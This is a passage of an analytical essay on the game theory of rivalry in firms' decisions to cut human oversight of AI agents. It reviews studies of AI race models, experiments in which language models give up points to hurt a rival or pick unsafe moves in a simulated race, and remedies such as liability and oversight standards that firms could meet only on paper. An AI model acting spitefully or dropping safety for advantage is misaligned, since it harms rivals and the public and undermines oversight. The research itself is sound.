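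Biologists call a behaviour evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has adopted it, a rare alternative can't spread. The original concept assumes an infinite population. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to finite ones. Population size matters because, in a small population, a player can get ahead by lowering the others' payoffs.

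To see how this works, suppose that Z competitors meet in random pairs and play the running example. One of them cuts oversight and always gets 9. The others usually get 10, but each has a chance of 1/(Z − 1) of meeting the cutter and losing 4. On average, they get 10 − 4/(Z − 1). The cutter does better than they do if its own loss of 1 is smaller than 4/(Z − 1), which is the same as comparing the threshold of 0.25 with a weight of

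w = 1/(Z − 1).

| Competitors (Z) | Cutter gets | Others get on average | Equivalent weight | Does cutting spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | Tie |
| 6 | 9 | 9.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 100 | 9 | 9.96 | 0.01 | No |

If a cutter instead takes its 4 equally from all its rivals, as in the section on many competitors, cutting also spreads only when there are fewer than five.

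Two applications suggest that this pressure can be harmful. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* examines contests that players pay to enter. When selection acts within a small population, players enter more often and try harder than players who maximise their own payoffs, and together they can spend more than the prize is worth. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) apply Schaffer's concept to small groups of countries and find that surviving preferences lead countries to reject a wider range of peaceful divisions of resources in favour of conflict.

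The analogy with firms is limited because imitation requires a firm to see what its rivals do and how well they are doing, and to copy them before the costs of their choices show up. If unsupervised AI raises sales quickly and leads to lawsuits only later, imitators will see the sales first. Selection can also happen without imitation, because firms that fail leave the market. Koçkesen and colleagues argue that when firms enter and leave according to profitability, rivalrous behaviour will thrive at the expense of profit maximisation. By their argument, the firm earning 0.406 in the pricing example would outlast the one earning 0.391, although both would have earned more without the rivalry.

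### Imitation in a model of the AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies imitation to an AI race. In its model, 100 players race in pairs over many rounds for a large prize. A player that ignores safety precautions moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Players tend to copy others who are doing better, and they occasionally try something new.

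Suppose that unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast and that the prize is large compared with the income from each round. When the risk of a setback is above 33 percent, everyone does better if all players are safe. But unsafe behaviour takes over unless the risk is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, Han and colleagues find a dilemma in which imitation leads the population to an outcome worse for everyone.

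Much of this dilemma would remain if players cared only about their own payoffs and not about their standing. If we set the prize per round of a safe race to 1, two safe players expect 0.5 each, since each wins half the time. A player that is unsafe against a safe rival always wins and finishes sooner, so it expects 1.5 × (1 − risk). This is more than 0.5 if the risk is below 67 percent, in which case a player that cares only about its own payoff would still choose to be unsafe.

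When the risk is between 67 and 78 percent, imitation leads to behaviour that looks rivalrous. At 70 percent, a player that abandons safety against a safe rival gets 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the rival loses nearly all of its 0.5. An observer who thought this choice was deliberate would infer a weight of at least 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. At 78 percent, the inferred weight would be one third.

The small-population effect explains little of this, since it is equivalent to a weight of only 0.01 among 100 players. The main cause is that the game is a stag hunt at these levels of risk. When half the population is unsafe, unsafe players do better than safe ones (0.34 against 0.25 at a risk of 70 percent), so a population that drifts between the two behaviours will spend most of its time unsafe.

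Han and colleagues find that in a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the final prize, imitation can spread safe behaviour even when everyone would gain from taking more risks. Whether imitation favours safety or risk depends on the payoffs, so an analyst can't assume a positive weight just because firms copy one another.

### What happens when everyone becomes more rivalrous

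A weight that helps one competitor may hurt both when they share it. In the duopoly, if both managers have a weight of w, each produces 1/(3 − w) and each firm earns

(1 − w)/(3 − w)².

| Weight of both managers | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0 |

In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) finds that whether a shared change in the weight has this effect depends on the stability of the equilibrium. (Milchtaich writes r for the weight on others' payoffs, so r = −w.) An equilibrium is stable if, when both firms produce slightly more than the equilibrium output, each would prefer to produce less, and unstable if each would prefer to produce even more. Milchtaich proves that when the weight rises gradually and players stay at a stable equilibrium, their material payoffs fall or stay the same. Their payoffs can rise if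 the equilibrium is unstable.

Milchtaich gives an example of two firms with a more complicated demand curve, which creates two equilibria. At the one with high output and low profit, a little mutual spite raises both firms' profits. Spite makes each firm want to produce more at any given output of its rival, but because this equilibrium is unstable, it moves to a lower output.

The stag hunt in which competitors get 5.5 when both cut oversight has the same oddity, that more rivalrous competitors appear to do better. Besides the two equilibria in which both keep or both cut, it has a third in which each keeps oversight with some probability. As the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.24, that probability rises from 50 to 90 percent, and each competitor's expected payoff rises from about 7.6 to about 9.5.

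But competitors are unlikely to stay at this equilibrium, because the slightest loss of trust makes them prefer to cut oversight, and a higher weight requires more trust. In practice, a general rise in rivalry will probably lower material payoffs or leave them unchanged.

Milchtaich describes an abrupt change in payoffs, like the drop at the threshold in the running example, as a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma. The drop occurs because the payoff when both competitors keep oversight plus the payoff when both cut it equals 15, which is also the sum of the payoffs to a lone cutter and a lone keeper.

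Milchtaich's result is consistent with the finding that rivalrous players can earn more. Milchtaich explains that the only spiteful firm in a duopoly of the kind Koçkesen and colleagues study will probably do better than its competitor. If both firms are spiteful, neither earns more than it would if both cared only about profit.

### Why the source changes the forecast

Suppose an analyst finds that two competitors behave as if w were 0.3. The source of that weight determines what will happen to it if conditions change.

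| Change | Taste | Fear of a rival's lead | Delegate's objective | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a lead becomes too costly | No change | Falls to zero | No direct change | No change |
| Rivals can no longer see the delegate's objective | No change | No change | No reason for a positive weight | No change |
| Many similar competitors enter | No direct change | Depends on who could use a lead | Depends on how rivals respond | Small-population effect fades |

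Several sources can also operate at once, and their effects do not simply add up. Suppose a competitor has a mild taste for being ahead, with a k of 0.2, and there is also a 20 percent chance that whoever is ahead will be able to take an amount equal to its lead from the other. Either source alone corresponds to a w of about 0.17, below the threshold.

Together, the motives make cutting dominant. A lone cutter expects 9.6 and its rival 5.4, so the lead grows from 3 to 4.2. Adding 0.2 × 4.2 for the pleasure of being ahead raises the cutter's utility to 10.44, compared with 10 if both keep oversight. Against a rival that cuts, keeping oversight gives 5.4 − 0.84 = 4.56 and cutting it gives 5. The combined k is 0.48, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32. An analyst who checked each motive separately would expect both competitors to keep oversight.

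## Measuring the weight in people, firms and AI agents

The thresholds in the earlier sections are useful only to someone who roughly knows a competitor's weight. The competitor's choices are a better guide to it than its statements, because few people admit that they would give up some of their own payoff to see a rival lose. But this holds only for choices where lowering the rival's payoff also lowers the competitor's own.

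### Finding the point of indifference

Suppose an experimenter offers someone two options. Option A gives 10 each to the chooser and a rival. Option B gives the chooser 9 and the rival a smaller amount, y. The chooser's utility is 10 − 10w from A and 9 − wy from B, so the two are equally good when

w = 1/(10 − y).

The experimenter lowers y step by step and notes where the chooser switches from A to B.

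| Rival's payoff under B (y) | Weight above which B is better |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.10 |

Someone who chooses A when B would give the rival 7, but switches to B when it would give the rival 6, has a weight between 0.25 and 0.33. When y is 6, B has the same payoffs as cutting oversight alone in the running example. To look for negative weights, the experimenter can raise the rival's payoff instead. A person who gives up 1 so that the rival gets 14 instead of 10 has a weight below −0.25.

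A second list can start with the chooser behind. Option A now gives 6 to the chooser and 9 to the rival, and option B gives 5 to the chooser and y to the rival. If the chooser's weight is the same ahead and behind, both lists give the same estimate of it. Someone with the Fehr-Schmidt preferences described earlier, who dislikes being behind but doesn't enjoy being ahead, never switches in the first list. In the second list, the same person switches once y falls below 7 if their α is 1. An experimenter who used only the second list would record a weight of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that this person would cut oversight against a careful rival.

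Both lists assume that people choose what they prefer, but people also make mistakes. A common remedy is to assume that the chance of picking B rises smoothly with its advantage:

chance of B = 1/(1 + exp(−r × advantage)).

Here r is the chooser's precision. When y is 6, B's advantage is 4w − 1, which is −0.2 for someone whose weight w is 0.2. That person picks B by mistake 12 percent of the time if r is 10, and 45 percent of the time if r is 1. One choice of B is therefore weak evidence of a weight above 0.25, so the experimenter has to repeat the questions to estimate both r and w.

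The rival must also have no chance to respond. Otherwise, B might be a warning or a punishment, and either can make sense for someone who cares only about their own payoff.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists have used such choices for decades to measure social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. The usual test today is the Slider Measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf published in 2011. It has six main items, each with a range of ways to divide money between the chooser and a stranger. Researchers calculate an angle from the average amounts given to each side and use it to class the chooser as altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive.

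The test is too coarse to distinguish between the weights that matter in the running example. In one item, the options run from 100 for the chooser and 50 for the stranger to 85 and 15. Choosing the second end over the first lowers the chooser's payoff by 15 and the stranger's by 35, so it is worthwhile only at a weight above 15/35, or about 0.43. In the other five items, everyone with a weight between 0 and 1 makes the same choices. A person with a weight of 0.3, who would cut oversight in the running example, therefore gets the same score as one with a weight of 0.05, and the test classes both as individualistic.

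An older test comes closer to measuring this weight. In a typical item, participants can choose 480 for themselves and 80 for another person, 540 for themselves and 280 for the other, or 480 each. Competitors pick the first option, which gives them 60 less and the other person 200 less than the second, so their weight must be above 0.3. Au and Kwong reviewed studies of social value orientation in 2004 and found that a little over a tenth of participants were competitors. Most of those participants were dividing small sums with strangers. The heads of competing laboratories know their rivals and reached their positions partly by competing, so the share of competitors among them could be quite different.

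The orientation does predict some behaviour. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 326 people played one of two versions of the centipede game. Two players take turns to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass, and whoever stops takes three quarters of it, leaving the rest to the other player. More prosocial people passed more often. But stopping doesn't show that a player has a positive weight, because even a player with a weight of zero will stop on the first turn if they expect the other player to stop next. Stopping then earns them 30, while passing would earn them only 20.

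### What pay contracts and safety policies reveal

An analyst can't have a company work through a list of options, so they have to look for traces of the weight in its documents. The closest thing to a written weight is a contract that ties a manager's pay to rivals' results. Suppose a manager's bonus is 3 percent of the firm's profit minus 1 percent of its rival's. The bonus is proportional to the firm's profit minus one third of the rival's, so w is 1/3. In the running example, the manager earns 0.20 if both firms keep oversight and 0.21 if only their firm cuts it, although the cut lowers the firm's profit by 1.

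Such a contract shows what the manager is rewarded for, but not what the owners want, since even owners who care only about profit may offer it for the reasons given in the previous section. It also leaves out the manager's own desire to win.

The choice of comparison group also affects whether the manager gains by cutting oversight. If the bonus subtracts 1 percent of the average profit of ten firms, and cutting oversight reduces only one of those firms' profits by 4, the average falls by 0.4. The manager would then earn 0.174 by cutting oversight, less than the 0.20 from keeping it.

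When a manager with such a contract cuts oversight, the comparison also may not be the cause. Suppose that only 3 of the 5 units of the firm's own cost are known before it pays the bonus. The firm's reported profit then rises from 10 to 11 when the manager alone cuts oversight, so a manager paid only for the firm's own profit would make the same cut.

AI companies' safety policies have sometimes included clauses about rivals. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm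 that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Companies revise these policies often, so the versions in force may differ.

Such clauses are not necessarily signs of rivalry, since a company with a weight of zero could have good reason to write one. Suppose the transfer is 6 and the first cut by either firm causes a shared harm of 4, while a second cut adds nothing. If its rival keeps oversight, a firm gets 10 by keeping it and 7 by cutting. If the rival has already cut, the firm gets 0 by keeping and 1 by cutting. It should therefore keep oversight until its rival cuts, then cut too. The reason given in Anthropic's footnote fits this case well, since most of the harm would happen anyway.

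Such a clause can also be a threat that deters the rival from cutting first, like the grim trigger in repeated games. A clause, like a cut itself, is evidence of a positive weight only if it lets the company relax its safeguards even when doing so lowers its own payoff, and neither clause allows that.

### AI models that give up points to hurt a rival

Researchers have begun to ask AI models to choose from lists of options. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight language models divide points between themselves and another model. A model first picked one of four options. It then learned whether it was ahead or behind, by a small or large margin, and could change its choice. Finally, it learned what the other model had supposedly chosen and could change again. The 56 pairings of models and 16 combinations of standing and rival's choice produced 896 conversations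 for each set of options.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues summarise the choices in three envy scores, which don't convert neatly into a weight. One of them, labelled "self-first", rises as a model gives up more of its own points. The options themselves are more informative, because each is best only for a certain range of weights. The next table lists the model's own points first.

| Option | First set | Best when w is | Second set | Best when w is |
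|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | Below 0.20 | 5, 7 | Below 0.17 |
| B | 4, 2 | 0.20 to 1 | 4, 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 1, −1 | Not below 1 | 2, −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −3, −5 | Not below 1 | −1, −6 | Above 0.75 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose B in the first set and kept choosing it in the second, describing it as good for both sides. Mistral Small 3.2, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues consider the most cooperative model, also reliably chose B in the first set and cited fairness. But in that set, B gives the chooser 1 point fewer than A and the other model 5 fewer. If Claude and DeepSeek were trading off points consistently, their weight was between 0.20 and 0.67, a range that includes the threshold of 0.25.

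Option A leaves the chooser 2 points behind, so a model might also choose B just to avoid being behind, even if it places no value on being ahead. GPT-5-mini gave roughly this reason, though it also cited a favourable margin. These two sets of options can't separate the two motives, because A is the only option that leaves the chooser behind.

Llama 4 Maverick went further in the second set, switching to options that greatly reduced the other model's payoff even when they also lowered its own. This suggests a weight above 0.67 at that point.

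Qwen3-30B started with A but switched to C after its rival made an aggressive move, giving up 4 points of its own to lower the rival's score. With the first set of options, the switch took 8 points from the rival, so preferring C to A implies a weight above 0.5. But B was also available, and C is better than B only if the weight is above 1. The model's first choice implies a weight below 0.2, so no constant weight fits both choices. Either Qwen's weight jumped when its rival turned aggressive, or the model overlooked a better option.

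The set-up may also have encouraged rivalry. The prompts described the task as a 100-point evaluation and included whether each model was ahead of or behind another. A model might reasonably have concluded that its job was to win. If so, the weight came from the task and could disappear in a different one.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models envy questionnaires written for people. The models' average ratings for being bothered when outperformed ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a seven-point scale. GPT-5-mini gave the highest ratings and Claude Haiku some of the lowest. Answers expressed more hostility in abstract comparisons than in workplace stories. These ratings can't give a value for w, because the models didn't have to give up anything to express envy.

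### Separating preferences from mistakes

When a model gives little to a partner, it may not care about the partner, or it may have failed to think ahead. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and mistakes together. Their model allows for five ways in which choices can depart from the best one:

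- choosing imprecisely between options of similar value
- giving too little weight to later rounds
- looking only one round ahead
- repeating or avoiding the previous choice out of habit
- choosing at random.

Researchers tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) on fifteen choice tasks. Ten were established tests, including versions of the slider, and the researchers designed the other five. The models also played three games with a scripted partner, each in 500 scenarios. In the games, players paid into a common fund, tried to prevent a shared loss, or drew on a shared resource.

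The two methods gave very different results when the models had no instructions about what to value. In the choice tasks, all three models valued a partner's payoff about as much as their own (w ≈ −1), but in the games they gave it almost no value (w ≈ 0). Poor planning doesn't explain the gap, because even in the last round, with nothing left to plan for, the models took more for themselves than the choice tasks predicted.

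A weight measured with a list of options may therefore not predict behavior in a competition, but estimates from one game did help to predict choices in another. To learn how an AI agent will treat oversight in a race, an analyst would do better to watch it in a similar contest than to give it a questionnaire.

The results are less informative about rivalry than they seem. Abels and colleagues' utility function doesn't let a model put a negative value on its partner's payoff, so spite can enter only through the size of the gap between the two payoffs, whoever is ahead. A competitor with a weight of 0.5 wants a larger gap when it is ahead and a smaller one when it is behind, so it looks as if it likes inequality in the first case and dislikes it in the second. The scenarios included head starts for either side, so these two effects could cancel out. A model's w could therefore be positive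 even though the estimated weight on the gap was close to zero in both the tasks and the games.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 profiles describing what to value. The models followed extreme instructions closely. In the games, those told to care only about a partner's payoff put an average of 93 percent of their concern for money on it, and those told to ignore it put 5 percent. They followed intermediate instructions less closely. Models told to put half their total weight on widening the gap put only 27 percent on it. An owner who gives an AI delegate a moderately rivalrous objective may therefore get a less rivalrous delegate than intended, and should test it before relying on it.

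Saponara and colleagues similarly found, using social value orientation, that models could act out a weight without having a stable one of their own. The eight models' own scores on the slider task changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. But when prompted to act like a person with a given score, the models generally stopped the centipede game less often the more prosocial that score was.

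### Weights that change during a game

Another way to estimate w is to work backwards from what competitors do in a market. In the duopoly of the previous section, two managers with the same weight each produce 1/(3 − w). If each firm's output is q, then

w = 3 − 1/q.

An output of 0.4 implies a weight of 0.5, and an output of 0.25 implies a weight of −1, as if each firm valued its rival's profit as much as its own. But two firms that care only about their own profits can also restrict output to 0.25 if each expects the other to retaliate against an increase. The formula therefore measures how competitively firms behave, whatever their motives.

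Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had AI agents based on Gemini Pro play this kind of game and another in which agents bid for shares of a resource. Agents instructed to maximise their profit in the current round only settled at the Nash equilibrium, as competitors with a w of 0 would. When agents were asked to think about total profit and given an explanation of how everyone could gain from lower bids, two agents in the bidding game came close to the outcome with the highest combined payoff, which would correspond to a w of −1.

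Yao and colleagues describe the agents with a weight, θ, on other players' payoffs. It equals −w and changes every round. If agents can see what the others do, θ equals the share of rounds remaining as long as everyone cooperates. Halfway through a ten-round game, θ is 0.5 and w is −0.5, and at the end both are zero. If a rival takes more than its cooperative share, θ falls to nearly zero at once.

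This rule was derived from the agents' written reasoning and fitted to the same experiments, so it describes those experiments but has not yet passed a separate test. The prompt for the bidding game also told agents to punish exploitation, which may account for part of the sudden fall. Because θ can't go below zero, the rule can't represent an agent that wants its rival to do badly.

If a real competitor's weight moved like this, a value measured during friendly relations would be too low for a race. Suppose two agents in the running example have weights of −0.5 and would cut oversight only if their weights rose above 0.25. If they lost all goodwill toward each other, their weights would rise to zero and they would still keep oversight. They would cut it if they reacted like Qwen3-30B, whose response implied a weight above 1. So an analyst needs to know both the starting weight and how far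 it rises after a provocation.

### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report how people behaved in a simplified AI race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company that could develop its technology safely, moving one step per round, or unsafely, moving one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each time. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

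Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but after the first round, people in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict what they did in the race, but it did not. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its unsafe share was higher, at 64 percent.

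The clearest other pattern they found was a reaction to the rival's last move. In one of their models, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. Someone who would otherwise make an unsafe move half the time would then make one about 70 percent of the time.

The effect in the paper's title is much less certain. People were more likely to be unsafe when they were behind only if both players had been safe in the previous round, and each further step behind then raised the odds by about a third. This result just reached statistical significance when the model accounted for each person's first move (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, neither the rival's last move nor the player's position quite reached significance.

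Even if both effects are real, they don't show that people cared about relative standing. Whatever the rival does, an unsafe move earns 1.4 points more than a safe one in the same round and takes 0.4 points from the rival. On these round-by-round payoffs alone, the threshold is −1.4/0.4 = −3.5, so only someone who valued a rival's point at more than 3.5 of their own would choose the safe move.

The setback risk is the main reason to be safe, and it falls only on players who win or tie. A player who is too far behind to catch up can make unsafe moves without risk and earn 1.4 more each time. A player who is slightly behind can gain a prize of 100 by catching up. So both have good reasons to be unsafe even when the weight is zero.

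The payoffs for the race as a whole give a better idea of what the experiment could reveal. Suppose each player had to choose once between being safe in every round and being unsafe in every round. Applying the method from the running example to the paper's expected payoffs gives these thresholds:

| Maximum risk | Threshold if rival is safe | Threshold if rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.94 | −1.16 |
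| 60% | 0.19 | −1.02 |
| 90% | 0.87 | −0.26 |

If everyone had a constant weight of 0.5 and expected a safe rival, they would all be unsafe at a maximum risk of 60 percent and safe at 90 percent. The experiment found no such change. But anyone who expected an unsafe rival would be unsafe at all three risk levels, even at a weight of zero, so the result may reflect what people expected of their rivals, which the experiment didn't control.

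The reaction to the rival's last move doesn't rule out a constant weight either. A competitor with a constant weight can ignore its rival's choice only if the effects of two cuts add together, as in the running example. In the race they don't, because a rival's unsafe move changes who is likely to win, so a player with a constant weight may still need to respond.

### AI models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) compares the people in this experiment with seven AI models that played the same race, each against a copy of itself. It also identifies the piece of information that best predicted a player's next move, and gives that piece's predictive power as a share of the total for all the information considered. The table covers people and five of the models.

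| Player | Unsafe moves in rounds 1 to 5 | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

People and GPT-5.4-nano were unsafe almost equally often, but people responded strongly to their rivals and GPT-5.4-nano did not. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival about as much as people did but was unsafe less than half as often. So the overall rate of unsafe moves is a poor measure of rivalry. People also varied more. A computer analysis found eleven common patterns of play, and all eleven occurred among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

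Claude Opus 5 is the easiest model to compare with the thresholds. It was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. If each risk level had the same number of races, its overall unsafe rate of 33 percent means that it was also mostly safe at 60 percent. If it was choosing for the whole race and expected its copy to do the same as before, those choices fit any weight from −1.16 to 0.19, and a model that cared only about its own payoff would make them too.

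This reading assumes that the model understood the payoffs. The study checked understanding in only one model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it worked out the state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Showing it the immediate payoffs and risks of each option raised its share of unsafe moves from 52 to 61 percent, although the game had not changed. A weight inferred from either figure would therefore reflect the model's skill at arithmetic as well as its preferences.

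In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead, which looked like a dislike of being behind. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, with 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. This is probably because unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them end up in front. The same effect could hide a real dislike of being behind, or make leaders look more aggressive than they are.

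Instructions had a far larger effect than position. Across the seven models tested with a full range of descriptions, changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to their unsafe moves. The study didn't vary how much the executive cared about a rival's payoff, but its results suggest that the instructions a firm gives an AI agent could matter more than any preference left over from training.

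### A test closer to the oversight decision

None of these experiments measures w in a choice about human oversight, but a fairly simple one could. Each participant would run a firm and decide whether to keep or cut human review of its AI agents' work, after the experimenter announces a rival firm's choice. Cutting review would always reduce the participant's payoff by 1 and would reduce the rival's by an amount that varies from 2 to 10. Because participants would already know the rival's choice, their expectations about it could not affect the results, as they may have in the race experiments. The rival would keep oversight in half the questions and cut it in the other half, to separate a liking for being ahead from a dislike of being behind.

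For AI agents, the experimenter would also have to vary the order and names of the options and check that the agent can work out the payoffs. The instructions should match the ones the firm uses, because the measured weight may change with the prompt.

The number of questions needed depends on how precisely the participant chooses. Suppose the true weight is 0.2 or 0.3 and the rival would lose 4. With a precision of 10, the participant cuts oversight 12 percent of the time at the lower weight and 88 percent at the higher one, so a handful of answers is enough to distinguish the two weights. With a precision of 1, the shares are 45 and 55 percent, and a difference of 5 points from an even split exceeds the usual margin of error only after nearly 400 answers. Few executives would answer that many questions, but an AI agent could do so in minutes.

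## Using the threshold to choose between remedies

Suppose a measurement puts both competitors in the running example at a weight of 0.5. That is above the threshold of 0.25, so both cut oversight and each ends up with 5 instead of 10. To restore oversight, a government or the competitors can raise the threshold to 0.5, lower the weight to 0.25, or remove the choice with a rule. The threshold is c/t − 1, so it rises when a competitor loses more or wins less by cutting oversight.

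### How large each remedy has to be

At a weight of 0.5, a competitor stops cutting once its own loss is at least half its rival's. At present it loses 1 and its rival loses 4.

- Liability for errors can raise the own cost, c, from 5 to 6. The cutter then loses 2 and its rival still loses 4.
- A tax can take 25 percent of the 4 units that the cutter wins from its rival. The cutter again loses 2 and its rival 4.
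- If the cutter has to return part of the gain to the rival, about 17 percent is enough. The cutter then loses 1.67 and the rival only 3.33.

Returning the gain takes a smaller percentage because it also reduces the harm to the rival, and that harm is part of what a rivalrous competitor wants. The amounts grow quickly with the weight on relative payoffs.

| Weight (w) | Own cost needed (now 5) | Tax on the gain | Share returned to the rival |
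|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 25% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 50% | 29% |
| 1 | 8 | 75% | 38% |

A real remedy needs a margin above these amounts, because they only make a competitor indifferent and because c is hard to estimate. If c is really 4.5, restoring oversight at a weight of 0.5 takes an extra cost of 1.5, a tax of 37.5 percent, or a returned share of 25 percent.

### Liability

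With liability, nobody has to inspect how a firm reviews its AI agents' work. A firm whose automated check catches more mistakes than its reviewers did can drop the reviewers and pay less in damages, which is a sensible result.

But the extra cost of 1 is an expected amount, so if only one error in five leads to a payment, each payment has to be five times as large. Liability is also weakest against the largest disasters, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. A firm worth 10 with a 2 percent chance of causing damage of 200 should face an expected cost of 4, but it can lose at most 10, so its expected cost is only 0.2.

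If insurers charge a firm the same premium whether or not people review its AI's work, that is an early sign that liability isn't raising c.

### Taxing or returning the gain

A tax on the gain from cutting oversight doesn't require proof of harm, but the gain is hard to identify. When only one firm cuts oversight, its profit falls from 10 to 9, so a tax on extra profit would collect nothing. An ordinary profits tax wouldn't help either, because it shrinks all four payoffs by the same percentage and leaves c/t unchanged. The tax has to fall on the business that a firm won by cutting oversight, and tax officials would struggle to separate that from business it won with a better product. If customers keep moving to firms that have dropped human review while the tax raises almost nothing, the tax isn't reaching the business it was meant to cover.

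Firms could return gains through a common fund that pays those who have lost customers. This has the same attribution problem, and firms that share revenue also have less reason to compete on price, so competition authorities would probably object. One sign that the fund is failing would be payments that follow ordinary changes in market share, regardless of who cut oversight.

### The windfall clause

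The most developed model of sharing concerns a windfall clause, a promise by firms to give away part of any extreme profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, enmity, e, measures how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own. With the clause, the winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. Winner and loser value the donated part equally, so winning matters less.

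How much less depends on what the firms think of the causes. The model measures this with a donation enmity, d, which is 0 if a donation is as good for a firm as keeping the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The pledge changes enmity from e to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The paper's main example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability μ of 2, and each firm knows the other's capability during the race. The next table applies the paper's formulas with d = 0.2. A safe win without a pledge is worth 1.

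| Share pledged (τ) | Enmity after the pledge | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 25% | 0.39 | 18% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 7% | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

The firms gain by giving money away because the lower chance of disaster is worth more to them than the money. But pledging half can be slightly worse for them than pledging nothing. When d is 0.4, the firms get 0.578 if they pledge nothing, 0.575 if they pledge half, and 0.6 if they pledge everything. When d is above about 0.42, even a full pledge isn't worth joining.

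Firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. If μ is 1, the limit on d rises to 0.56, which is higher than the enmity. Firms would then sign even if they liked the causes less than a rival's success.

The model assumes that the winner honours its pledge, although a firm with such a large prize might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. It also assumes that firms can't earn a windfall without risking disaster. To get everyone to sign, the paper suggests a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has joined.

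The paper seems too optimistic about the leader when it concludes that firms will rarely want to leave once they learn how capable they are. Under a full pledge with a d of 0.2, every firm gets 0.8. A leader whose capability is more than 0.4 above its rival's would expect more than 0.8 without the clause, because it could win while taking few risks or none. In the main example, the leader is that far ahead in 64 percent of races. The pledge therefore has to bind firms before anyone knows who is ahead, and a request from the front runner to renegotiate would be a sign that it doesn't.

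### A minimum standard of oversight

A rule that requires a certain amount of human oversight can work even at a weight of 1, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of c or t. But someone has to be able to tell whether firms obey it. If inspectors catch only some of the cuts, a firm that cuts oversight expects to lose the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. To add 1 to the own cost, the fine has to be 2 if inspectors catch half of all cuts. If they catch one in ten, it has to be 10, which is everything a firm earns when both keep oversight.

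What the inspectors count also matters, because a firm can meet a quota of human approvals by employing people who approve everything. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let dangerous commands through. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more useful measure of how well the company can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems. The company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

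An inspector could also plant mistakes in an AI system's output, as Yin and colleagues suggest firms do when they pay reviewers, and count how many the reviewers catch. A falling catch rate, or approvals that take only seconds, would show that a firm was meeting the standard only on paper. A standard could also fail in the opposite way, by keeping people in jobs that an automated check does better.

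### Lowering the weight itself

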